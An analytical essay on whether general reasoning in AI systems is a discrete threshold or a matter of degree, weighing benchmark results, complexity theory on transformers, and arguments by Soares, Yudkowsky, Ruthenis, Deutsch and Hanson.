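# Is general reasoning a discrete capability or a matter of degree?

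## What the question asks and the terms it needs

General reasoning is the ability to solve kinds of problems that one's training did not include, using steps that do not depend on the subject matter. AI researchers disagree about what sort of property it is. On the threshold view, a system either has it or lacks it, and systems that have it differ in kind from the rest. On the continuum view, it comes in degrees, and any dividing line would be arbitrary. On the specialisation view, no mind reasons generally, not even a human one, and all competence is limited to some range of tasks.

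Google released the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. In April it ranked first, with 98.13 per cent, in Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), which ranks models on competition mathematics. The AIME is an American high-school contest with whole-number answers, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes it as aimed at strong students on the olympiad track. That summer, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, tested the same model on 70 short text games that they had written for the purpose, without telling it the rules or the goal. In one game, the player learns to build a bridge and then reaches a gap too wide for it. To cross, the player must discover by experiment that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length.

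Gemini won 18 of the 70 games. When Battleday and colleagues ran it again with a short description of each game's rules but no hints on strategy, it won 69.

The 69 is at least as interesting as the 18, which could be read as showing that the system only seemed to reason. The games' rules exist nowhere on the internet, yet once the model had them in plain words, it could nearly always work out what to do. The hard part was finding the rules, and people found that hard too. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, but the players were mostly puzzle enthusiasts, some plays took more than an hour, and nobody knows how an average person would do.

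Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, won 50 games without the rules, and the small model Qwen 3.6 27B won one. A supporter of the threshold view can say that Opus 5 has crossed a line that Gemini had not, while a supporter of the continuum view can say that the three models differ only in degree. Battleday and colleagues speculate that developers now train their models on so many game-like exercises that a new short game falls between games the model has already trained on, which is roughly what a supporter of the specialisation view would expect. Knowing what the training consists of would help to decide between these views.

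### How a language model is trained

A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the network text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model's training distribution is the range and frequency of the examples it learns from.

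Nobody can survey that distribution for a commercial model, but Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, built a small model for which this is possible. It plays the 15 puzzle, a square tray of numbered tiles with one gap. Bhatia wrote each game as a "sentence", with sixteen tokens for the starting board and one for each move, and trained a small network to predict the next token on a million solved games, all from random starting boards. The network solved 99.9 per cent of new random boards. It had not memorised them, since there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

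Bhatia then gave the network a board one move away from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It did the same on a board that was already solved. The network assigned a probability of more than 97 per cent to its first wrong moves.

This happens because random shuffling almost always scrambles a board thoroughly. Only about one in three million random boards lies within 20 moves of the solution, so the network had almost no examples of easy boards. This is a controlled experiment on a tiny network trained only on tile moves, and it can't be used to estimate how a commercial model would handle the puzzle. It does show that a problem's difficulty is different from its distance from training data, meaning how far the problem differs from anything in the training distribution. People often confuse the two. A board one move from the solution is trivial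 for a six-year-old but very far from the network's training data.

After prediction training, the model goes through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one (a final answer against the key, a piece of code against its tests), and the training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to write out worked solutions, but someone has to supply the problems and the means of checking them, and those problems become part of the training distribution too. The guess about game-like exercises matters because a kind of problem that was far from one model's training may be close to its successor's.

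Much of the improvement from this second stage is in the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The network does only a limited amount of computation per token, but the steps it has written go back in as input, so it can carry a partial result forward. According to formal work cited in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, the transformer, the network design behind most language models, is capable of general reasoning when it can write out its steps. The essay also notes that a design may be able to run a procedure that training never finds.

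A score describes a model working with a particular budget for written steps and a particular harness, the software around the model that sets its tools, its memory and what it sees at each step. The budget can be very large. An entry in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad scored 30 points of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that it found the six proofs it submitted within about 707 million generated tokens. The harness can make a large difference or almost none. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model at best 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another, while Battleday and colleagues saw no gain from more elaborate harnesses in their games.

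### Near, far, and how to grade the difference

The definition of general reasoning at the start of this section has two parts. *LLM Generality* makes a similar distinction between thinking carefully, step by step, and doing so in novel situations. The first part is easier to test, because testing the second requires knowing what counts as novel.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a scale of generalisation that much of the later debate has borrowed. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task after seeing many earlier ones, as when a program tells cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation means handling a wide family of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. A robot that could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalisation means handling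 entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 Chollet counted living creatures as the only examples.

Bhatia's network shows only local generalisation. The hidden-rule games are harder to classify because the level of generalisation depends on both the problem and the model's training history. Winning one looks like extreme, or at least broad, generalisation for a model that has never encountered such a game, but may be close to local generalisation for a model trained on thousands of invented games.

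Chollet's definition of intelligence takes account of this. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises it as the speed at which a system acquires new skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed to acquire them. The paper concludes that general intelligence is a scale and not a binary property. That follows from the definition, but it does not settle the dispute in favour of the continuum view. Temperature is a scale too, and water still freezes at a particular point on it. No choice of measure can settle whether systems change in kind somewhere along the scale of generality, because that depends on the systems themselves.

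It is also hard to measure how far a problem is from a language model's training data, partly because it can differ in content, structure, length or form, or in several of these at once. About 18 months after the essay, its author wrote that there was still no good account of what lies inside or outside a model's training distribution. The author also reported that nearly all the specific failures that had seemed most telling in 2024 had stopped holding for leading models within four months.

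Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, argue for another direction, the complexity of the solution. Complexity differs from length, since a two-line logic puzzle may need a dozen inferences while a string of a thousand identical letters takes no thought. They would call a model a good reasoner if it keeps up its performance on problems whose shortest solutions are more complex than any in its training, for instance if it learns Roman numerals from IV and XX and can then read LXXXIX. Adding training data can't exhaust this test, because one can always set a more complex problem. But the test measures depth within one task, so a model could pass it perfectly for Roman numerals and fail at every other task.

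### Three questions that sound like one

When people ask whether general reasoning arrives suddenly, they may be asking whether a new internal procedure forms at some point in training or as models get larger, which would be a threshold in mechanism. They may be asking whether measured success jumps, which would be a threshold in performance. Or they may be asking whether competence appears in all fields at the same time. These questions can have different answers.

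A network learning to add long numbers might start by giving memorized answers and later form a procedure for carrying digits, which is a clear threshold in mechanism. But if it uses the procedure on one sum in fifty, later on one in ten, and only much later on all of them, its score will rise gradually, with no visible jump. Many separate procedures that each form abruptly, at different times, would also produce a smooth average score. Even a sudden jump in the addition score would not show whether the network had become any better at reading contracts.

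Test scores are a loose guide to mechanism in any case. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, put elementary questions to 18 models, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models solved every family at least once. When every attempt had to be right, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Do those models have the abilities in question? By the first count they have all of them, by the second they don't. (Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong in a trial, so the gap is wider than it would be on everyday questions, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from reading images.)

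On the third question, recent results look uneven. El País, in *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, reports two from November 2026. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. He had produced it with Anthropic's model Claude, and several independent checking programs accepted it. In the same month, Claude Fable 5.2 met the client's standard on 41.25 per cent of 240 real freelance jobs. The comparison is not controlled, since a proof assistant can check every line of a proof and a client's brief is much vaguer. Still, anyone who expects a model to become competent at everything at once has to explain the gap.

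The threshold view is true only if the answers on mechanism and breadth are both yes. A leap in scores would be the most visible sign of it, but the view could still be true without one if the new mechanism took over slowly. The continuum view allows any number of new mechanisms, as long as no single one makes a system general. The specialisation view allows new procedures and sudden leaps within a field, but its answer on breadth is always no.

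### What each view predicts, in invented numbers

Suppose researchers test an earlier and a later model on problems at three distances from the earlier model's training data (near, medium and far). The figures in this example are invented.

| Success, per cent (invented) | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuum view, earlier model | 95 | 60 | 15 |
| Continuum view, later model | 98 | 80 | 40 |
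| Threshold view, earlier model | 95 | 10 | 5 |
| Threshold view, later model | 97 | 90 | 88 |

The near column doesn't help decide between the views, which is inconvenient because near problems are the easiest to write. The views differ in how much success falls with distance. Under the continuum view, the drop from near to far shrinks from 80 points for the earlier model to 58 for the later one. Under the threshold view, it shrinks from 90 points to 9, so distance barely affects the later model's success.

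Under the specialisation view, the far column has no single value. Suppose half the far problems are hidden-rule games and half are contract disputes, and the earlier model solves 15 per cent of each. The later model's training added a great many games but no contracts, so its success might rise to 64 per cent on games and 16 per cent on contracts. The average is 40 per cent, the same as in the continuum row. The continuum and specialisation views therefore cannot be distinguished by a single average over fields, only by looking at each field separately and asking what went into the training.

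The threshold rows can mislead, because a system's score on a whole task can rise steeply while its reliability on each step improves gradually. If a problem takes n steps, all of which must be right, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving it is p to the power n. *LLM Generality* reports a version of this argument from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who say that a system with a 5 per cent failure rate per step will usually fail a task of 15 steps. Its chance of success is 0.95 to the power 15, or about 46 per cent. For the same task, the chance is under 4 per cent at 80 per cent reliability per step, 21 per cent at 90, and 86 per cent at 99. The rise is steeper for tasks with more steps. Some reports of emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, may reflect this effect.

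The formula is crude because it ignores that errors in real work cluster and that a model that checks its chain of thought can repair a bad step. But it can still reproduce the invented threshold figures for far problems. Raising reliability per step from about 82 to about 99 per cent raises success on a 15-step problem from 5 to 88 per cent. If the two models are a generation apart and nothing in between has been tested, the result looks just like a threshold. A model with 95 per cent reliability per step would score about 46 per cent, revealing that the improvement is gradual.

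## The case for a threshold

Most supporters of the threshold view base it on a theory of what general reasoning is, not on test scores. According to that theory, a partly general system is either impossible or of little value.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave one version in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022). He expects that some team will eventually train a system that works very well in domains far from its training distribution, as humans do and chimpanzees do not. It would master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. Soares calls this moment a "sharp left turn". He also thinks the system's good behaviour won't carry over with its abilities,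 but one can reject that claim and still accept his forecast about abilities.

Soares argues that ability would spread this far because many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, since a simple logical structure underlies them all. He compares this with arithmetic, where a few laws cover the endless facts about what happens when people pool their bags of apples and share them out again. Anyone who knows the laws can stop collecting the facts. He pictures good thinking as a well that a system slides into if training pushes it far enough.

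The image of a well explains why very different systems might end up reasoning in the same way, but not why they should get there fast. For that Soares relies on human evolution, and he admits that he is stating his position more than arguing for it. He says he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence contradicted his picture, or if AI passed some impressive level of ability with no sharp turn. He can't specify that level and only hopes to know it when he sees it. He also grants that most of the advance evidence he expects is already in, so people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late, which he acknowledges is awkward for a theory.

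### How a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky address the question of speed in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main analogy is nuclear fission. A neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, and k is below 1, a single neutron starts a chain of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. At k = 1 the sum has no limit, and the reaction runs away.

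When an engineer adds a little more uranium and k moves from just below 1 to just above it, the chain reaction grows instead of dying out, although the individual collisions are the same as before. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that something like this happened to our ancestors, whose brains grew gradually and never acquired a special module for engineering.

The fission analogy shows that gradual causes need not have gradual effects. But the fission threshold exists because neutrons produce more neutrons, so the analogy only works if something in reasoning multiplies in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what that is. They suggest it could be communication, abstract concepts, a mixture of factors that all had to be good enough, or something nobody has thought of. For AI, they add the possibility of systems that build better systems.

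The supplement also leaves open how far current models are from the threshold. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another of its pages, guesses that GPT-5 was still less general at reasoning than a human child, because it had plausibly memorised a vast number of shallow patterns where a child uses deeper ones. It says the gap might close with a little more scale, one new algorithm, or four. It also notes that there was no exact day on which computers started playing chess at human level. So the proposed threshold is a region where consequences change quickly, and it could lack a sharp boundary.

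### A property with nothing in between

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI safety, makes a stricter claim in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). He thinks that a system either is generally intelligent or is not, and that generally intelligent systems work differently from all others. He uses "general intelligence" to mean roughly what this section calls general reasoning, but adds that every step of it aims at some outcome.

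He knows it sounds odd to say that human thought, which is messy and poorly understood, comes in only two states. To make the idea seem less strange, he offers two precedents, one from the theory of computation and one from probability.

Turing-completeness is the precedent from computation for such a threshold. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if it can run every program. Ruthenis takes the gap between sets that meet this standard and sets that fall just short as proof that an important capability can be all or nothing.

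In the precedent from probability, a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning under uncertainty leave only one possible set of rules, the ordinary laws of probability. A reasoner who breaks those laws can accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. For example, someone who is 60 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow, and also 60 per cent sure that it won't, should be happy to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. They would spend $1.20 and get back exactly $1. Ruthenis concludes that the structure of reality may allow only one way to implement certain capabilities, and that general intelligence may be one of them.

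However, probability gives little support to the claim that there are only two states. Nobody obeys its laws perfectly, and a person whose two beliefs add up to 101 per cent loses only one cent, while the person above loses twenty. If general reasoning is like probability, there is one ideal and minds are closer to it or further from it, which a supporter of the continuum view could accept. The claim that nothing lies in between therefore depends on the comparison with computation.

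The physicist David Deutsch reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that knowledge grows by small improvements, but that occasionally one of them makes a system universal in its field. Roman numerals, for example, need new symbols as numbers get larger, whereas ten digits are enough to write any whole number in place-value notation. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations made a similar jump, and that people are now "universal explainers". On this view, a person could understand anything that any other being could, given enough time and memory, and we can extend both with tools. He regards the alternative, that some things lie beyond us for reasons no amount of extra speed or memory could fix, as little better than an appeal to the supernatural. He also thinks that a program that creates no explanations is not even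 partway to being a universal explainer, however well it performs.

Place-value numerals are a good example of a small change with unlimited reach, but that reach doesn't include everything there is to know about numbers. Someone who has learned the notation can write down any number and still have no idea which ones are prime. Deutsch also offers no test for whether a program has created an explanation, and he says himself that we don't yet understand how creativity works.

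### Building new concepts and using them at once

Ruthenis describes the all-or-nothing ability as the ability to represent any whole made of smaller parts, including kinds nobody has met before, and immediately use that representation to solve problems. People constantly combine parts this way, treating a series of chess moves as a strategy, a crowd of traders as a market, and a sequence of words as a plot. The whole follows rules of its own, so knowing grammar tells you very little about how stories work.

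He thinks that any capable agent would need this ability. The world is too large to fit in an agent's head in full detail, so the agent has to work with summaries, and it can't know in advance what the next useful summary will look like, because subjects can differ as much as chemistry and geopolitics do. He also thinks that humans have the ability without restriction. Some systems are too complicated for us to hold in mind, but we can work through them with pen and paper, so he considers this limit one of quantity only.

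Ruthenis gives an example in the discussion below the essay. Suppose you lose all memory of tic-tac-toe. Someone explains the rules, gives you an hour to think, and then has you play against a machine that moves at random. You would win easily. You might play some imaginary games during the hour, but you would see from the rules that the centre is a good square, rather than starting with random moves and slowly finding out what works. Ruthenis regards going from the structure of a problem to a decent strategy without practice as general intelligence at work.

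Battleday and colleagues ran something close to this test when they told Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules of their games, and it won nearly all of them. Their test differed in that the model could also learn from its moves as it played. Still, the result looks a lot like the ability Ruthenis described, which he believes this kind of system lacks.

### Ready-made modules with slots

Three years before that experiment, Ruthenis offered an explanation for successes like this. A language model told that vulpnftj = −1 answers 2 when asked for 3 + vulpnftj, though the string "vulpnftj" had almost certainly never served as a variable in its training data. The model has picked up something new from the prompt and used it correctly, which seems to be general reasoning.

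He doesn't think so. He imagines that the network already contains a procedure for arithmetic with a list of variables, where each entry has a slot for a name and a slot for a value. The model would put "vulpnftj" in the name slot and −1 in the value slot. It would have learned something, but only in a way that training had prepared it to.

He then extends this upwards into a tree of modules. A module for solving arithmetic equations sits above the one that stores a variable's name, and has a slot for the form of the equation. A module for solving equations in general sits above that, and can solve differential equations when given the right settings. A module for mathematical reasoning is near the top, beside similar trees for physics, philosophy and literary analysis. If a user asks for thoughts on the meaning of life in the manner of Genghis Khan, the model selects modules for the man,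 the period and the philosophy, and combines them. There are enough combinations for nearly any request, but the model can gain new modules only through training, not while it is running. Borrowing two terms from psychology, Ruthenis says language models have a great deal of crystallised intelligence, meaning stored knowledge and skill, but no fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new.

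This picture seems compatible with anything a model could do short of a scientific revolution. If a model plays a new game well, the game may be close enough to games it already knows that a weighted mixture of their strategies works. If it copies the style of an author who appeared yesterday, it may have learned from many known authors to treat style as a variable it can fill in. Ruthenis sees this problem. He concedes that in the limit a tree of modules would amount to full general intelligence, since there may be a limited number of different types of problem, and he falls back on the claim that this would be an extremely inefficient way to get there.

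That concession weakens the contrast. A module near the top of the tree could have one slot for the rules of an unfamiliar task, another for its goal, and a procedure that works out a plan from the two. It would pass the tic-tac-toe test. Calling it a very abstract module or a core of general intelligence seems to be a choice of words, unless inspecting the network reveals a difference between the two. Ruthenis agrees that tests of behavior can't settle the question and hopes that tools for inspecting what networks have learned will.

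Ruthenis also cautions that the mechanism of general intelligence may form some time before anybody notices its effects, which makes outside tests weaker still. At first, the mechanism may get little of the system's computing power and seldom be used. Old habits may override it, and the system may lack the experience to direct it well. He points out that modern humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilisations. In the terms introduced earlier, he predicts a threshold in mechanism, followed some time later by a threshold in performance.

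He doesn't know how long the interval would be, but he guesses that an artificial general intelligence would be powerful almost from the start, because today's models already have far more computing power and stored skill than the new mechanism would need. The interval might last only a few steps of a single training run. Its length matters for testing the view, because a long interval would produce the same slow, uneven improvement that the continuum view predicts.

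### What Turing-completeness requires

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. He showed that one such machine, with the right table, can imitate any other if a description of the other machine is written on its tape. Any system that can do the same is called Turing-complete.

A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape is an example of something that falls short. To check whether the brackets in a formula match, it has to count how many are open. A machine with a hundred states will lose count at around the hundredth open bracket, and one with a thousand states will get further but fail in the same way. Adding a tape to write on removes the limit. In some cases, then, a change of design removes a limit that enlarging the system never would, and Ruthenis is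 right that the difference is one of kind.

He is less right about the systems that fall just short. A machine with a stack (a memory in which it can only reach the top item) instead of a tape can match brackets to any depth, but it still can't run every program. Computer scientists have described many classes like this between the simplest machines and Turing's, so a system can gain a great deal of generality before it reaches full universality.

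In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out where transformers stand on this ladder. They considered a transformer that must answer without writing anything down first. Such a network has a fixed number of layers, which run one after another, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A longer problem has more tokens, so each layer does more work, but the number of consecutive steps stays the same. They proved that a network like this can only solve problems in a class called TC0, assuming that the numbers inside it have limited precision, as they do in real networks.

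TC0 contains the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. The circuit's gates compute "and", "or", "not" and majority votes, and the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Multiplication and sorting are both in TC0, but many problems that people solve by following a procedure step by step seem to lie outside it.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that what a transformer can compute depends on how many intermediate steps it writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains very little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can do everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, on inputs of any length. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers with a small change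 to the standard design can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This class of problems, called P, includes most of what people use computers for.

### A thousand swaps

Suppose five people sit in a row in the order A, B, C, D, E. The people in seats 1 and 3 swap places, which gives C, B, A, D, E. Then the people in seats 3 and 5 swap, which gives C, B, E, D, A. Then the people in seats 1 and 2 swap, which gives B, C, E, D, A. The problem is to work out who is in seat 1 after a thousand swaps.

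This is tedious but easy with a pencil if you write down the whole row after every swap. Each new row depends only on the previous row and one swap, so the work per row is small and never increases. A transformer that writes out its steps can do the same, writing a short piece of text for each swap.

A transformer that has to answer at once could combine the swaps in pairs, all at the same time, then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. Each round halves the number of pieces left, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. A network with only enough layers for ten rounds can handle a thousand swaps but not a million. More layers raise the limit without removing it, just as more states did for the machine that counts brackets.

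With four seats, there is a cleverer method that takes the same number of rounds for any length. Most theorists believe there is no such method for five, because tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC1, which they think is larger than TC0. Nobody has proved that NC1 is larger, so the limit on transformers that answer at once depends on that assumption.

About the strongest mathematical support for the threshold view is that a chain of thought lets a network solve a much larger class of problems, which no increase in the number of parallel operations would do. But any transformer that can write tokens and read them back is already past this threshold, including small models from 2019 that could barely write a coherent story. If this is the threshold for general reasoning, language models crossed it long before anybody thought they could reason.

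Besides, training may never find the procedure that the theorem permits, and the theorem does not account for mistakes. A network that gets each new row right 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand swaps without an error. All the differences between good and bad reasoners on this task lie above the threshold, and they are differences of degree.

### Objections to the analogy

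The discussion under Ruthenis's essay reached a similar point without the theorems. His main opponent there, a commenter called cfoster0, doubts that any all-or-nothing property of intelligence remains to be achieved.

Cfoster0's opening objection is that Turing-completeness is a very low bar. Rule 110, a row of black and white cells, meets it with just eight rules. Each rule sets a cell's next colour based only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Ordinary computers met the bar decades ago. If cognition is like computation, its threshold could be just as low, and the neural networks of 1995 might already have passed it, in which case all the progress since came after the threshold was crossed.

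Ruthenis replied that if a simple all-purpose algorithm had been useful at the size of a 1995 network, people would have discovered it by hand and now use it for everything from sorting to image recognition. He thinks general intelligence is only worth having to a system that already has a large model of the world and many rules of thumb, which those networks lacked.

But cfoster0 had not said that the algorithm would be useful by itself. A system that can run any program doesn't help you find the program you want. For example, one possible starting row of Rule 110 would make it play excellent chess, but searching for that row would be impractical. Minds might likewise all have the capacity for general thought but differ in how many good concepts and methods they have collected. cfoster0 seems to have the stronger argument here, because progress above a low threshold can still be slow and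 take many resources.

Cfoster0 then asked whether the threshold was supposed to be in a mind's architecture, the algorithm it runs, or the content it has learned. Ruthenis answered by distinguishing the ability to construct any mathematical object, which requires Turing-completeness, from a planning algorithm that can use any such object. The essay had conflated the two. According to Ruthenis, only the planning algorithm is general intelligence, and it is all-or-nothing because the Turing-completeness it presupposes is all-or-nothing.

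This reply answers the objection that every laptop would count as a general reasoner, since a laptop can run any program but doesn't plan with new concepts. It's doubtful, though, that a capability must be all or nothing because something it requires is. Playing the piano requires a piano, which you either have or don't, yet pianists vary widely in skill. Ruthenis could require his planner to accept every possible object, so that one accepting nearly all of them would fail by definition. That would make the property all or nothing, but it wouldn't show that the last few kinds of object matter much.

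Cfoster0 supported the point with the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats every computable process as a possible model of its world and plans with all of them at once. No agent could be more general, but AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can run it. The approximations that people can run haven't produced gains to match their generality. Cfoster0 concluded that the important part is accumulating concepts and methods, which happens gradually. Neither convinced the other, and Ruthenis eventually suggested that they couldn't get much further without mathematical models and experiments.

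Another reader could see a difference in kind between Turing-complete minds and lesser ones only by imagining infinite memory and speed. Real minds have finite amounts of both, the reader argued, so they fall on a fairly smooth scale, and their knowledge grows in lumps rather than in a single all-or-nothing step. Whenever this reader tried to treat general intelligence as a yes-or-no property, they ended up either doubting that humans have it or believing that most animals and language models do.

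Another reader accepted that universality is all or nothing but still expected no jump. On this view, the rules of thumb that a system learns become steadily more complex and general until they count as universal, and the system barely changes as it crosses that line. This may be the most damaging objection, because it starts from Ruthenis's own premise. It also resembles his caveat about a mechanism that forms early and takes over late.

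The two positions differ on what happens after a system crosses the threshold. Ruthenis expects a system that can build new concepts from its own earlier ones to become self-sustaining. Each advance would help it make the next, and it would no longer need experiments or further training to correct it at every turn. The other reader agreed that such a feedback loop could exist but pointed out that many already do, such as AI systems that help researchers build better AI systems, and saw no reason why the new one should be much stronger.

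The two also discussed how to test for universality. A researcher could train a model on everything people knew up to a certain date, then see whether it makes the discoveries that came later. Ruthenis worried that if those discoveries came soon after the cutoff, the model might only be combining existing ideas. A model that has read everything can connect a fact from physics with one from biology even if no single person knows both. If the discoveries came eighty years later, the test would demand genius, and most people would fail it. There should be a fair interval in between, but he didn't know how to find it. The other reader proposed removing one field, such as complexity theory, from the training data and giving the model the problems that led people to invent it. That seems more practical, though it would be hard to remove every trace of a field that has influenced so many others.

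### A loop instead of a module

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the dispute that Soares started, describes in more detail what such a loop might consist of. It begins with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new information. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, improved in a similar way, but it had a simulator that could always determine who had won. Proof-checking software now provides the same kind of check for AI systems that search for proofs.

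Humans built mathematics without such software, relying on a sense of whether ideas fit together and are worth pursuing. The review calls this sense discernment, and people also use it in law, business and military strategy, where no perfect checker exists. The review lists three ingredients of open-ended progress: producing ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that new ideas can build on old ones. A system with all three can go arbitrarily far beyond its training, but one that only produces ideas will drift into nonsense unless a person selects the good ones.

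According to the review, written when OpenAI's o1 was recent, public language models did not have the full set to any significant degree. They lacked lasting selection. When scientists realise that a belief is wrong, they drop it, and the next edition of the textbook leaves it out. A language model can notice and correct a mistake within a conversation, but the correction doesn't change the network itself.

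This version of the argument improves on earlier ones because it identifies something that multiplies, which the fission analogy lacked, and replaces Ruthenis's single hidden mechanism with three ordinary abilities that researchers can examine separately. But it also makes the threshold less likely to be general. If the loop closes wherever reliable selection is available, it should close first in mathematics and programming, where software can check the work, and later or never in fields that depend on judgement. There would then be a series of thresholds at different times, while the threshold view needs a single one that covers every field.

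### The forecast of March 2025 and how it turned out

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis drew on his view of language models to predict that no known method would lead to general intelligence. He had come to think that a model is competent only at problems whose solutions appear in its training data and at problems very similar to those. He was not fully committed to this view, but he expected rival views to lose their remaining plausibility by the end of 2025.

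That did not happen. Ruthenis was most clearly wrong about agency, by which he meant staying on course through a long task as it becomes more complicated. He wrote that language models still seemed as terrible at this as in the days of GPT-3.5. METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, has since published figures that are hard to reconcile with a lasting failure of this kind. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the current Claude model when Ruthenis was writing, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 60 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 320 minutes, although a correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

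AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared METR's measurements with *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress that the group published in April 2025. Progress on coding tasks was 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory in the group's original graph, which contained an error, and 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the group's model. Even the lower figure is far from the steep diminishing returns that Ruthenis expected.

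He had answered this sort of evidence before it appeared, noting that METR's tasks are tidier than real work and that the easiest way to do them is often the correct one. The objection has some merit, since Claude Fable 5.2 still failed more often than not on real freelance jobs, which are messier. But a system that could sustain work no longer than GPT-3.5 would have been unlikely to complete as many of those jobs as Claude Fable 5.2 did.

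He did better on mathematics, at least about the direction of progress. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, by the end of 2025, but allowed that it might take years. In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier, on which the best score was then about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the tier and that Epoch AI considered it saturated. His date was too early for that tier, which did not exist when he made the prediction.

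He also predicted that reinforcement learning would not meaningfully generalise beyond domains where answers are easy to verify. The evidence is mixed. Models have made their greatest advances in mathematics, where software can check a proof, and the gap between those advances and the results on freelance work is roughly what he predicted. But he also expected models to fail reliably outside the environments they had trained in, and Claude Opus 5 won most of the hidden-rule games. On his account, it could have done so only if its training had already included very similar games.

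He predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. This prediction is nearly impossible to grade because he was thinking of the effect of a much larger network, but in the same passage he expected OpenAI to give the name GPT-5 to a combination of its existing products.

Ruthenis doubted that longer chains of thought would lead to models "solving" mathematics, but he wrote that if they did, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. A perfect score on FrontierMath would not be enough, since the people who set those problems already know the answers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that El País reported would come much closer, if it is correct and Claude supplied the main ideas. Ruthenis had warned that apparent discoveries by AI usually turn out to be less impressive on inspection,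 either because a human chose a problem that was already close to being solved, which was not true of the Riemann hypothesis, or because a human picked the one good suggestion from many bad ones.

These failed predictions count against Ruthenis's separate claim that language models are below the threshold and will stay there, but they don't refute the idea of a threshold. Someone who believes in one can now say that the models have crossed it, or that they are still approaching it with a much larger tree of modules than Ruthenis thought possible. He expected general intelligence to come from a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and it is too early to check that prediction.

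## The case for a continuum

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2008 about whether a single AI project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson finds this implausible because he thinks a mind has no central part that a researcher could find and improve. He uses "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks, and he thinks a mind has a high average because it has many good parts. Most tasks use several of those parts at once, which he thinks would be enough to explain why people's scores on different tests are correlated.

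Hanson points out that much of the work in software consists of rebuilding an existing part to work in a slightly different setting. Programmers try to avoid this by writing more abstract parts, but they usually find that hard. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference, whereas getting the details right mattered a lot. He compares people who hope for one decisive invention to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and expects a blacksmith to forge it.

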